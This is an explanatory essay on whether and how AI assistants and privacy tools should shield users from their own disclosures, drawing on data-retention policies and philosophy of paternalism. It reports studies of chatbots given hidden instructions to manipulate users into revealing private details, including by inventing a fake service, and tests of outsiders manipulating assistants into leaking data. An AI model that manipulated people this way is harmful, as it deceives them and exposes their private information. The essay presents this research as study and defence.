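# When an AI assistant should protect users from their own disclosures

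## What does protecting a user from their own disclosure involve?

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for everyday tasks like drafting emails, fixing code and asking about symptoms. To get a useful answer, they type, paste or upload material. Any information that reaches the assistant this way is a disclosure, whether or not the user meant to send it. For example, someone who pastes a forty-page document to get a summary may not know that page thirty has a phone number on it.

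Some disclosures matter more than others, such as personally identifiable information (PII), credentials and information about third parties. PII identifies a particular person and includes names, addresses and account numbers. A credential is a password, key or other secret that gives whoever holds it access to a system. Third parties, whom users often write about, are people who take no part in the conversation.

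The assistant, or software between it and the user, can ask for consent before the user sends anything, warn about a risky detail, replace the detail with something harmless, or block the message. Each of these measures may spare the user harm, but may also override a decision that was the user's to make. Protection can therefore be paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good.

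### An invented example

Suppose a woman has written a short script that fetches her appointments from her clinic's booking system, and it has stopped working. She pastes the script into an assistant and asks for a fix. In the same message, she says her doctor has just prescribed sertraline, an antidepressant, at 50 mg a day, and asks what to expect, given that her brother Daniel has bipolar disorder. She has forgotten that the script contains a live API key, a string of characters that the booking system accepts in place of a login.

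The assistant doesn't need the key or Daniel's name. It could find the fault in the script just as easily with a dummy string in place of the key. It needs the drug and the dose because the question is about them. The diagnosis may matter too, because antidepressants can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder, which is why doctors ask about family history.

### Where the message goes

Once she presses send, her message goes to the provider's servers, and the model processes all of it, including the key, to produce a reply. No setting or later deletion can undo that. The text usually stays on the servers afterward, and few people would worry if it didn't.

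According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps a chat until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days. The exceptions are chats it has already de-identified and separated from the account, and anything it must keep longer for security or legal reasons. A file the user saved separately remains after the chat is deleted. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30 days for Claude, while Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* sets automatic deletion at 18 months unless the user picks another period. OpenAI keeps temporary chats for up to 30 days, and Google keeps them for 72 hours. Deletion therefore removes the main stored copy, but often after a delay, during which the clinic key still works for anyone who gets hold of it.

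Many assistants also have a memory that carries facts from one conversation into the next, so her prescription could come up weeks later in a chat about travel. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) reproduced ChatGPT's settings for an experiment. Those settings have separate switches for memory and training, so opting out of training does not turn off memory.

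People may read the conversation too. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies, and that they may see whole conversations. They do not see usernames, but this would not protect Daniel, whose name is in the message itself. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes indicates where the user may live. OpenAI first uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal details from the text, but acknowledges that some get through.

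Opting out limits human access to a user's chats but doesn't end it. OpenAI lists four reasons its staff and contractors may open a user's content: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support, handling legal matters, and improving its models. Opting out removes only the last. At Google, if a user turns off the Keep Activity setting, reviewers can't use her future chats to improve the product unless she sends feedback, but they may still see those chats for safety purposes. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, detached from her account, even if she deletes her own copy.

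The opt-out mainly limits training. When a Claude user switches the setting off, Anthropic stops using her chats for future training, but what she sent earlier stays in training runs already under way and in finished models. This matters because of memorisation, where a language model can sometimes reproduce pieces of its training data when someone prompts it in the right way. Nezhad and colleagues cite the Korean chatbot Lee Luda, which was accused of leaking addresses and bank account details from the messaging data used to build it.

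Courts can stop a company from deleting users' chats. In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to retain consumer chats, including ones that users had deleted. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says that the order ended on 26 September 2025 but that the company still held some data from April to September of that year. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld orders that OpenAI turn over 20 million chat logs, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. In March a magistrate judge added 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

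Demands aimed at particular users are far rarer. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for content in the first half of 2026. That is about double the 75 in the previous half-year, when OpenAI disclosed data in 62 cases, but very few compared with the more than 900 million users Cox mentions. Providers don't control every route by which chats reach court. A Washington Post review, which the Daily Herald carried, found a dozen court cases citing chatbot transcripts, and in many of them the police or the opposing party had found the transcript on the user's own device.

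A provider cannot hand over data it never stored. The order in the New York Times case did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. But from 9 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts to its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations that had such an agreement, to look for patterns of misuse across many requests.

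The remaining risks are breaches and shared links. A breach exposes whatever the provider still holds, so deleting conversations beforehand helps. Opting out of training helps only to the extent that it leaves fewer copies. A user who shares a link to a conversation publishes it, sometimes more widely than she intends. In 2023, private conversations with Bard (now Gemini) appeared in Google's search results, and later reports traced them to Bard's sharing feature. Deleting the original conversation doesn't remove copies that a search engine or a reader has already made.

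### Four points at which protection can act

Protection can happen on the user's device before anything is sent, when the message reaches the provider, in the model's reply, or afterwards in logs and memory.

Nezhad and colleagues built a panel that runs on the user's device. When the user clicks send, the panel holds the message back, and a detector in the browser marks names, email addresses, phone numbers, physical addresses, social security numbers and dates of birth. The user can replace each detail with a label or a fake, make some of them more general, or send the message unchanged. Protection at this stage can prevent all the risks that arise at the provider, which can't store, review or surrender a detail that never left the device. But it only works for details the detector recognises. A tool with this panel's categories would flag Daniel's name but miss the API key, which is the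 most dangerous detail in the message.

A filter on the provider's side inspects the message before the model receives it. By then the text has crossed the network and the provider has held it at least briefly, so the user has to trust the filter to discard the original. If it does, the key stays out of the model, the chat history, the memory and the training data. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) tested a related arrangement for assistants that deal with outsiders on a user's behalf. One model selects only the user data the task needs, a principle known as data minimisation. A second model talks to the outsider and receives only that selection, so it cannot reveal the rest. The tests used invented user profiles and an outsider who asked manipulative questions, such as one claiming that the information would help save the Earth from aliens. An ordinary assistant built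 on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld when the outsider asked plainly, but only 45% under manipulation. The two-model version protected 97% under manipulation.

When an assistant warns a user that "your script contains a live key", it has already received the key, and the provider has very likely stored it. The warning may still help, because the user can cancel the key and may not paste the next one. But if the reply prints the repaired script with the key still in place, the chat history then holds two copies. Before an assistant sends an email or fills in a form, it has a last chance to stop information from spreading further. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* presents a module called PrivacyChecker, which makes the model judge each item before it shares anything. On a benchmark of such tasks, the module cut leakage from 33% to 8% with GPT-4o,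 an OpenAI model from 2024.

Once a user has shared something, the provider and the user can only prevent it from spreading further. The provider can filter stored text before reviewers see it, as OpenAI does, and the user can delete the chat or clear the memory. Nezhad and colleagues point out that relying on protection at this stage is difficult because people differ in what they consider sensitive, and developers struggle to accommodate each person's view once the data has left users' devices.

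Early protection therefore prevents the most, but it usually has the least information. A simple detector in a browser may flag that "50 mg" looks like a dose, but it cannot tell that the question depends on the dose. The model can work that out, but only from text it has already received.

### Who has the last word

Designs also differ in who decides what gets shared. In a consent-based design, the provider states its terms, offers some settings and lets everything through. Google's notice, for instance, asks Gemini users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. The woman in the example could have read that notice, agreed with it and still sent the key, because she did not know the key was there.

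An advisory design flags a detail or suggests an edit, and the user decides. Nezhad and colleagues' panel works this way, and so does Rescriber, an earlier research tool that they describe. Rescriber lets users choose between redaction, which replaces a detail with a placeholder such as [NAME1], and abstraction, which replaces it with something more general, such as "a city in New York State" for "Yonkers". Advice about whether to send a detail has to appear before the user sends the message, so advice in the model's reply comes too late.

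A default-protective design redacts or blocks material unless the user or, at a workplace, an administrator overrides it, often after the user has given a reason. A tool need not treat the key, the dose and the name the same way. Casper, another research tool, automatically replaces PII with placeholders but only warns about sensitive topics.

### Contextual integrity

The dose in her message can't be classed simply as private or public, because it is no secret from her pharmacist. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information preserves privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. The theory describes a flow by five parameters, which are the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information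 moves, such as a promise of confidentiality). In Microsoft's example, an assistant booking a visit to the doctor should pass on who the patient is and whatever history bears on the visit, but leave out insurance details that the booking doesn't require.

Daniel's diagnosis has moved twice.

| Parameter | Daniel tells his sister | His sister tells the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Daniel | His sister |
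| Recipient | His sister | The company that runs the assistant |
| Subject | Daniel | Daniel |
| Information type | A psychiatric diagnosis | A psychiatric diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, within the family | The provider's terms, with storage and possible human review |

The diagnosis is the same in both columns. The second flow is questionable because it has a new recipient and looser terms that Daniel never agreed to. Leaving out his name mostly removes him as the subject, but not completely if the account identifies his sister and she has only one brother.

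Her own dose is a harder case. A doctor would have a duty to keep it confidential, while a conversation with a chatbot has no such legal protection, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). Yet she is asking much the same question she would ask a doctor, for the same reason, and people have had only a few years to form expectations about what an assistant may do with such information. Bagdasarian and colleagues call defining privacy norms an open problem and work instead with simple directives from the user, such as an instruction to share whatever helps with the task. That leaves the decision with her, which is reasonable for the dose, since she typed it on purpose, but less helpful for the key.

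## When is such protection paternalistic, and what could justify it?

The woman with the broken script mentioned her dose on purpose but sent her key by accident. Philosophers who write about paternalism mostly agree that this difference matters, but they disagree about how much, and about what a bystander may do when someone knowingly takes a bad risk. They had governments and doctors in mind, so some of their arguments fit an AI assistant better than others.

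### Mill's bridge

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict an adult's liberty to protect others, but not for the adult's own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), he imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back. Mill thinks this does not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one wants, and he does not want to fall into the river.

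Mill then limits this permission to cases where harm is certain. When harm is merely possible, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so the bystander should warn him and let him go. Mill makes exceptions for children, the delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

The pasted key resembles Mill's case of the unsafe bridge, because the user no more wants to send the key than the man wants to fall. Mill's bystander may seize the man without a word only because there is no time to warn him. In a chat window there is almost always time, since a tool on the user's device can hold the message while she reads a one-sentence warning. A short hold and a warning do everything that the bystander was entitled to do. A block that she cannot lift goes further, like continuing to restrain the man after he has been told of the danger and has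 said that he knows about it.

Mill also thinks the law may require poisons to be labeled, because a buyer cannot wish not to know that the product is poisonous. A notice that a script contains a live key is a similar kind of label. The comparison gets weaker when notices are repeated, though. A tool might flag every name in every message, and a user can reasonably wish not to keep seeing those notices.

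Mill would let the law make sellers record who bought a poison and for what purpose. Requiring a user to type a reason for an override is similar. But Mill proposed the register to catch poisoners, not to protect buyers from themselves, so it supports recording reasons where somebody else is at risk. It would be an odd way to protect a user's own health details, because the record of her reasons would itself be sensitive. Mill also objected to taxing alcohol merely to make it harder to get, which he thought differed from prohibition only in degree. The same objection applies to hiding an override behind four menus.

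### What counts as paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a strict version of the usual definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, on which interfering with someone without her consent is paternalistic only if the sole reason for it is a belief that it will be good for her. Someone who does not know what another party is doing to her has not consented to it. Dworkin says a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with any smoker's liberty.

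Applied to measures meant for the user's own good, the definition sorts them like this:

| Measure | Does it interfere? | Does it lack her consent? | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning before she sends the message | No | Yes | No |
| Redaction that she switched on herself | Yes | No | No |
| A hold until she confirms | Briefly | Yes | Barely |
| Redaction of her dose without telling her | Yes | Yes | Yes |
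| A block on her dose with no override | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Silent redaction can be worse than a block, though it looks gentler. If a filter deletes "50 mg" before the model receives the text, she gets a general answer about sertraline and may mistake it for one about her dose. With a block, she at least knows that something stopped her. Dworkin counts withholding information that a person has a right to as a clear case of interference. Silently removing the key would not spoil the answer, but she would never learn that her script contains one, and she might later paste the script somewhere less secure.

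Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with someone's means from interfering with her ends. A driver who cares more about safety than convenience but leaves her seat belt off has chosen a means that defeats her own end. A motorcyclist who would rather feel the wind in her hair than be safer has a different end. Swapping the key for a dummy string corrects a means, since the user wants a working script and still gets one. Removing the dose because psychiatric details ought to stay private replaces the user's end with someone else's.

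### Feinberg on whether the choice is really hers

*Harm to Self* (1986), by the American philosopher of law Joel Feinberg, gives the fullest treatment of the distinction between soft and hard paternalism. Soft paternalism lets the state stop a person from harming herself only when her conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also lets the state override the fully voluntary choices of competent adults. Feinberg doubted that the soft form was really paternalism. He argued that a choice made in ignorance is not truly the person's own, so stopping it does not thwart her will.

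Feinberg argues that the more serious, likely and irreversible a harm is, the more voluntary the choice to risk it must be, and the surer a bystander should be that it is voluntary. If a man is about to spread cherry jam on his toast thinking it is strawberry, nobody is justified in stopping him. If he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, a bystander must step in and find out whether he knows what he is doing. By this standard, a tool may reasonably stop a message to ask about a live key but not about a misspelt street name.

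Feinberg notes that a risk sometimes looks unreasonable because a safer route leads to the same goal. If the person does not know about the safer route, her choice is less voluntary than it seemed, and a bystander may stop her to point it out. He must let her go on if she still prefers the risky one. Feinberg does not count it against her choice that someone else thinks the goal is not worth the risk, because this would bring in the bystander's values. So an AI assistant may tell a user that she can ask the same question without her brother's name, but it should let her decide whether the answer is worth letting a company know about her antidepressant.

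Feinberg treated a person's sovereignty over her own life as all or nothing. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) explains that, in his view, the state may not override a competent person's voluntary choice even when a little coercion would prevent a large harm. Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, calls such absolutism fanaticism. He points out that his property rights cover his spare shirt button, and that it would be absurd to uphold his right to the button whatever the consequences. A theocracy interferes with self-determination far more than a seat-belt law does. Arneson's argument would allow an assistant to flatly refuse to accept, say, online banking passwords, since hardly anyone's plans in life depend on sharing one with a chatbot.

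Another reason not to apply Feinberg's ban mechanically is that he was writing about criminal law. Arneson notes that Feinberg accepted discouraging smoking as a reason to tax cigarettes. A chat filter imposes no criminal penalty, and a user it blocks can usually try another assistant. Feinberg's strict rule may therefore not apply to the filter, but his question about whether the choice is really the user's own still does.

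### Defaults and bans

A tool can also protect people through its default settings, without closing off any choice. In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), Thaler and Sunstein defend this approach for institutions in general. A cafeteria manager has to put the food in some order, and the order affects what people eat, so she may as well put the fruit before the desserts. In one study they cite, initial enrolment in a retirement savings plan rose from 49% to 86% when employees had to opt out rather than opt in.

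An assistant has no neutral setting, because sending whatever the user pastes is as much a default as replacing secret keys with dummy strings. Thaler and Sunstein suggest ways to choose a default when nobody can measure directly which is best for people. The designer can pick what most people would choose if asked, make everyone choose, or pick the default that the fewest people reject. A toolmaker could apply the third method by counting how often users restore redacted text. If they restored nearly every medication dose but hardly any keys, the tool should redact keys and leave doses alone.

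Thaler and Sunstein think defaults are powerful partly because of inertia, so if few users undo a redaction, it could mean that they agree with it or that they can't be bothered to undo it. Critics of nudging also object that it often works without people's awareness and takes advantage of poor reasoning. Telling people about a default may help with the first objection, and Dworkin mentions a study of end-of-life care in which doing so did not weaken the default's effect. A visible placeholder in the user's message also tells her about the redaction.

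In *Against Autonomy* (2012), Sarah Conly argues that all this is too timid. She says nudges give "the worst of both worlds", because they manipulate people and still leave them free to smoke. Her example is a man about to drink antifreeze that he thinks is a sports drink. She would tell him what it is, and if he refused to believe her, she would pull his arm away. She would extend this to laws against cigarettes and limits on personal debt, wherever errors in thinking lead people into serious harm and the benefits of intervening outweigh the drawbacks.

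Suppose a user sees the warning about her key, replies that the key expired last year, and is wrong. Conly would block the message if the stakes were high enough. Feinberg might also hold it for as long as the user was mistaken. They disagree about a user who knows the key still works and wants to send the message anyway. Feinberg thinks an informed and settled choice must be respected. Conly doubts there is a clear line between being informed and being ignorant. She says motorcyclists who ride without helmets "sort of know" the danger without really appreciating it.

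Conly's argument is about laws passed by elected governments. She trusts officials to judge better partly because they are not themselves tempted by the bad choice at that moment. A company that benefits from its users' data lacks that detachment, so her argument supports a data protection law better than it supports a company's own filter.

In his review of *Against Autonomy* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dworkin objects that the book treats liberty as one good among many, when for Mill it was part of what makes a human life worth living. He also points out that people do not always put their health first. Some cancer patients refuse chemotherapy to keep their fertility, and in medicine, competent patients have the right to make such decisions even when their health will suffer. Privacy, too, is only one of the things people care about. A woman frightened by a new prescription may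 want a precise answer tonight more than she wants to keep the prescription secret. A filter designed only to prevent leaks would not account for that preference.

### Privacy that people do not want

In *Unpopular Privacy*, the legal scholar and philosopher Anita Allen (2011) considers cases where people don't want privacy. She argues that people undervalue several kinds of privacy, including data protection, and gives reasons for imposing them by law. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks it is always better to educate, reward or nudge people, and treats coercion as an exception.

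Her reason is that dignity, trust and reputation keep a person's social, economic and political options open over a lifetime. She would limit some freedom now to preserve more later, much as Mill did when he denied that anyone could validly sell himself into slavery. Mill's case is extreme, since the slave gives up all his future liberty in one act. Someone whose diagnosis leaks might lose a job but would still be free, so the analogy is loose for most of what people tell an assistant.

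Later regret is another possible justification for protection. Eric Posner, in *Liberalism and Concealment*, notes that the law protects children from websites that ask for their information, but has not extended this to adults, who "blunder, too". Arneson explains why regret would not satisfy Feinberg. Young people may take up smoking knowing that older smokers tend to wish they hadn't, but their choice is still voluntary, so on Feinberg's view their later regret would not justify overriding it. An assistant can therefore fairly warn users that they may regret a disclosure, but the prospect of regret can justify blocking it only for someone who accepts hard paternalism.

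Several of Allen's examples also restrict the recipient of information rather than the person disclosing it. They include laws that keep website operators from collecting personal information, and confidentiality rules for employees and professionals. Laws that require strippers to wear thongs are an exception, because they restrict what people may reveal about themselves. These rules for recipients support limiting what an AI company may collect more than they support stopping a user from sharing it.

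Privacy law mostly gives people rights and leaves them to weigh the harms and benefits of each use of their data. Their consent then makes almost any use legitimate. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove (2013) argues that this consent is often not meaningful. Making the decision for them, he argues, would be an even more direct denial of their freedom to consent. Evidence could show how much users of AI assistants understand, but the dilemma would remain even if they understood a good deal.

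Losses of privacy add up, which is part of the difficulty. One message about poor sleep reveals little, but a year of messages about sleep, work and a marriage can reveal a lot. A user who considers each message separately never considers how much she has revealed overall, and a warning about a single message does not help her do so.

In a later paper, *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, Solove (2021) calls managing one's own privacy a vast and never-ending project that does not scale. He wants to rely less on individuals and have the law regulate how organisations use, keep and pass on information. A legal limit on how long companies may store chats, for instance, would protect the woman in the example without preventing her from saying anything. This approach avoids much of the dilemma, but it does less to protect the key, because anyone who already has it can use it until she cancels it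 or it expires, even if the chat has been deleted.

### Protection that only looks paternalistic

Some measures override the user to protect someone else, so they are not paternalistic. If a filter removes Daniel's name to protect Daniel, Mill's rule against interfering for a person's own good does not apply. The user, his sister, can accept risks to herself but not on his behalf. It is a separate question whether she wrongs him by asking about him, and she may well have a good reason to ask.

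An employer that uses software to stop staff from pasting customer lists into a chatbot is protecting its customers and itself. An employee may find the software clumsy or insulting, but she can't object that the risk is hers to take, since the list isn't hers. If the same software stops her from sharing her own prescription because the employer thinks she will regret it, it is paternalistic.

A provider might also delete passwords from stored chats because a breach that exposed them would be expensive. That is self-protection, but suppose the company did it purely for the user's good. Dworkin describes a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money and leaves that child's share to another to manage. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is not clear that the father has interfered with anyone's liberty. Similarly, a user has no obvious claim to have a company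 store her password, and deleting it from the stored copy takes away nothing she wanted. The company needs a better reason to refuse to discuss her dose, because that denies her something she did want.

The case is different if a law forces the provider to refuse. Feinberg's example is a law against lending at very high interest. The law punishes only the lender, but it stops the borrower from getting a loan he wants, and it does so for his own good. A ban on assistants accepting health details would be paternalistic towards users in the same way, even if it never mentioned them.

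Motives are often mixed. A company may say it is protecting users when its lawyers are mainly worried about lawsuits. One way to check is to ask whether anyone would still want the measure if the user's own interests were set aside. A block on sharing customer lists clearly passes this test, because it protects the customers. A block on users describing their own symptoms probably passes only if the company fears liability, in which case the company should say so.

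### Can a company that profits from data warn people against sharing it?

AI companies can use chats to improve their products, so they have a reason to want some of what a cautious user would hold back. Mill saw a similar conflict of interest in gambling houses, whose owners cannot advise impartially about gambling. He did not decide whether to ban the houses, but he wrote that alcohol sellers' interest in promoting excessive drinking justified the state in imposing restrictions and requiring guarantees.

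Jack Balkin, a law professor, has proposed that companies such as Facebook and Google should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, similar to those that doctors, lawyers and accountants owe their clients. He calls them "information fiduciaries." If AI companies had such duties, warning users about what they disclose might matter less. A good doctor encourages patients to describe their symptoms fully, and in return she keeps what they say confidential.

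Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that this can work for companies whose business depends on pervasive surveillance. Directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit from what a loyal adviser would refuse to do. Khan and Pozen also fear that the proposal would make people complacent about the platforms' power and lead lawmakers to give up on stronger regulation too early. Tamara Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, agrees that the proposal's supporters are vague about how to reconcile duties to users with duties to shareholders.

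The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2020) defends the model and reports that it had support from both US parties. The conflict with shareholders is perhaps the easier objection to answer, because directors routinely obey laws that cost shareholders money, and a duty to users could be another such law. That answer doesn't address the risk of complacency. The objection about surveillance also seems weaker for an assistant funded by subscriptions than for a platform funded by advertising, though a subscription business may still want to use chats for training.

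Users still have reason to believe the warnings they get, because advice against the adviser's own interest is usually credible, as when a bartender tells a customer he has had enough. The warnings a company leaves out are more worrying. The company's interests mostly match the user's when it comes to keys, since a leaked key is embarrassing and of little use for training. The company has more to gain from personal details, which help an assistant tailor its replies and may lead people to use it more.

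A general notice can also serve the company more than the user. Google's request that people keep confidential information out of Gemini is honest, but it leaves users to do the filtering themselves. A company's claim to be protecting users is more convincing when the company also gives something up, for example by not training on the text it flags. A detector that runs on the user's device and is independent of the company avoids most of this conflict of interest.

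### Five conditions for stepping in

The arguments above suggest five conditions for overriding a user's disclosure for her own good, each of them open to dispute.

One condition for protecting a user from her own disclosure is that she does not know what she is sending, or does not know something important about where it will go. Mill and Feinberg would both allow at least a pause in that case. Conly's doubt about what it means to be informed poses a serious problem for this condition. If a user must vividly appreciate a risk before she counts as knowing it, almost no one counts as informed, and soft paternalism becomes hard paternalism. Feinberg saw this danger and did not require perfect deliberation. A narrower test is whether the user would be surprised to learn that the item was in her message. A tool can find this out by telling her.

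The harm should be grave or hard to reverse. Someone with a disclosed key can do great damage quickly, before its owner cancels it. Disclosing a diagnosis rarely leads to a sudden loss, but it cannot be undone. Solove's point about accumulation counts against any such threshold, because a long series of disclosures may do serious harm even though no single one would have justified stepping in.

Detection has to be accurate. Mill's bystander knows that the bridge is unsafe, and repeatedly stopping people from crossing safe bridges would be a nuisance. A detector can correctly identify a string as a key but wrongly treat it as a risk, because the key may be a dummy or the user may have already cancelled it. To find out, the tool needs context, which it gets by reading more of what the user wrote. So a filter meant to protect privacy could become more accurate by intruding on it more.

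Nobody should use a stronger measure where a milder one would work, as Allen and Mill agree, but a lot depends on what counts as working. Conly observes that about a fifth of American adults still smoked when she wrote, despite years of education and high prices. If a warning keeps users from sharing seven keys in ten, someone has to decide whether the other three justify a block. It also isn't always obvious which measure is milder. A user might prefer a single automatic replacement of a key with a dummy string to a warning that interrupts her every afternoon.

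Finally, she should be able to override the decision. In a blog post quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy, Cass Sunstein argues that officials make mistakes too, and that this is a strong reason to respect freedom of choice. The same holds for software. Conly's antifreeze drinker is the hard case because he would certainly use the override. A block without one would be better for him if the detector was right and the harm was as bad as it looked. An override also makes sense only for risks that are the user's to take, so she can waive protection for her own dose but not for Daniel's diagnosis or her employer's key.

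## Do users know what they are giving away, and is their consent enough?

A consent-based design leaves the decision to the user, which respects her choice only if she knows roughly what her message contains and what the company will do with it. Researchers have read real chats to study what people send, and have asked people what they think they have agreed to.

### What people send

For *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues sampled 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used GPT-4 to sort the conversations by task and a commercial detector to look for personally identifiable information (PII). It flagged PII in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit or debug code. People who want a letter translated or a script repaired paste in text that was meant for another purpose, and they share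 the names and numbers in it during a task that few would think of as personal.

These rates are rough. WildChat's users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats, so they may have been less careful than most people, or may have wanted to do things they didn't want tied to their own accounts. Many of the names the detector flagged may have belonged to characters in stories. But WildChat's creators had already removed some PII, and the detector missed a lot of sensitive material that doesn't identify anyone, such as sexual preferences and drug habits. Most of the strings it labelled as international bank account numbers were actually API or subscription tokens, which are secrets like the key in the broken script.

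For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Yao and colleagues read 200 ChatGPT conversations from the winter of 2022–23. One user asked for help with code containing two phone numbers that the task didn't require. Another pasted an email exchange about poor living conditions, along with the name, email address and phone number of the staff member handling the complaint.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analyses 1.24 million messages from ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who were paid to donate their entire conversation histories. Of these messages, 34.5% contained personal information, and the median user had disclosed some within the first 14% of their history. The donors didn't know when they wrote the messages that researchers would read them, so the data reflect ordinary behaviour better than WildChat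 does, although people with the most to hide may have declined to take part. The 34.5% figure isn't comparable with the 48% for translation, because it counts single messages and uses a broader definition of personal information.

These counts don't measure how much people sent without noticing. Someone who types that she is 34 and has two children presumably knows she has typed it. But people may not notice everything in the text they paste, and the phone numbers in the code look like an oversight.

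Even a user who rereads every word may not know what her words reveal. Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then had a language model guess each person's age bracket, gender and country from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5% of a person's message history contained most of the evidence for country and gender.

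The model relied heavily on stereotypes. It misidentified half of the women as men and placed no user aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. A user therefore can't tell whether a company's software would guess correctly about her, or how a wrong guess might harm her. In Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), the privacy researcher Jennifer King imagines a user who asks for heart-friendly recipes. The software classifies her as unhealthy, and she starts to see advertisements for medication.

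### Details that a chatbot draws out

People also share things they hadn't planned to share when they started typing. Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed a man who had told a chatbot that he missed his dead brother, then described many of his memories because it kept asking. "He wanted to know everything," the man said of the chatbot.

Nothing suggests that anyone had designed that chatbot to collect his memories. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, built chatbots that did have such a purpose. Each one helped with an ordinary task while following a hidden instruction to obtain private information, in most of the tests of one particular type. It estimated from the conversation how willing the user was to share and how precise their answers were, and chose a tactic to match:

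| The user seems | The chatbot's tactic |
|---|---|
| Willing and precise | Moves gradually from a harmless topic to a sensitive one |
| Reluctant but precise | Makes a wrong guess about the user, who then corrects it |
| Willing but vague | Mentions what other people do, and asks about the user |
| Reluctant and vague | Gives a misleading reason for needing the detail |

It then reworded its reply so that the question would seem less intrusive.

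The experiment had 84 participants, mostly students in China, who each held nine conversations on a website that looked like ChatGPT. They believed the study was about their general experience with chatbots. Chatbots that used these tactics obtained at least one detail of the type they sought in 61.7% of conversations. Chatbots with the same hidden goal and the same rewording, but no tactics, did so in 20.2%. The paper also gives this baseline as 32.7%, so the tactics roughly doubled or tripled the success rate, depending on which figure is right. Success varied from 98% for lifestyle details to 44% for information used to prove identity.

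In one conversation, a student wanted help managing time before exams and mentioned a distracting online game. The chatbot offered to set up personal reminders, a service that did not exist, and the student gave it a phone number. Another participant refused to hand over a work password because company policy forbade it.

The participants did not notice that the chatbots were manipulating them. They trusted the version that adapted its tactics about as much as the version without tactics, and trusted it more when it sought private information of any type. Many assumed that it asked questions to help it do its job. By contrast, participants in an earlier experiment, *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), felt that the chatbots asked for too much.

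The experiment was small, and the researchers counted details without verifying them, although participants said afterwards that they had used real information. It shows what a malicious chatbot can do, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT or Claude behaves this way. Still, several platforms let anyone publish a customised chatbot, so a malicious one would be easy to build. A user who answers its questions acts willingly in a sense, but Mill and Feinberg would hardly count the choice as her own if it rested on an invented reminder service. Nothing she accepted when she signed up would have warned her about such a deception.

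### What people agree to

For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues had to read 28 documents to learn how six American companies use their customers' chats. OpenAI spread the information over six of those documents, including four pages of frequently asked questions. The researchers found the task hard even though they do this work professionally, and they think it may be practically impossible for consumers.

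They concluded that all six companies appear to train their models on consumers' chats by default. The companies differ in whether they let users opt out, as the table shows for 2025.

| Company and assistant | Trains on consumer chats by default | Way to opt out |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Apparently, judging by a notice in the chat window | None stated |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, since September 2025 | Yes |
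| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Yes, by turning off Keep Activity |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | None clearly stated |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic used to train on a user's chats only if she opted in. It has since reversed that default, and it now keeps the chats of users who allow training for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who opt out. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still trained on users' conversations in September 2026, and that users could turn some of this off in their settings.

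Only Microsoft told its users that it removes names, phone numbers and similar identifiers from chats before training on them. Other companies may do this without saying so. King told ABC News that outsiders know very little about how companies clean the data, so even a user who read all 28 documents would not know what happens to her brother's name.

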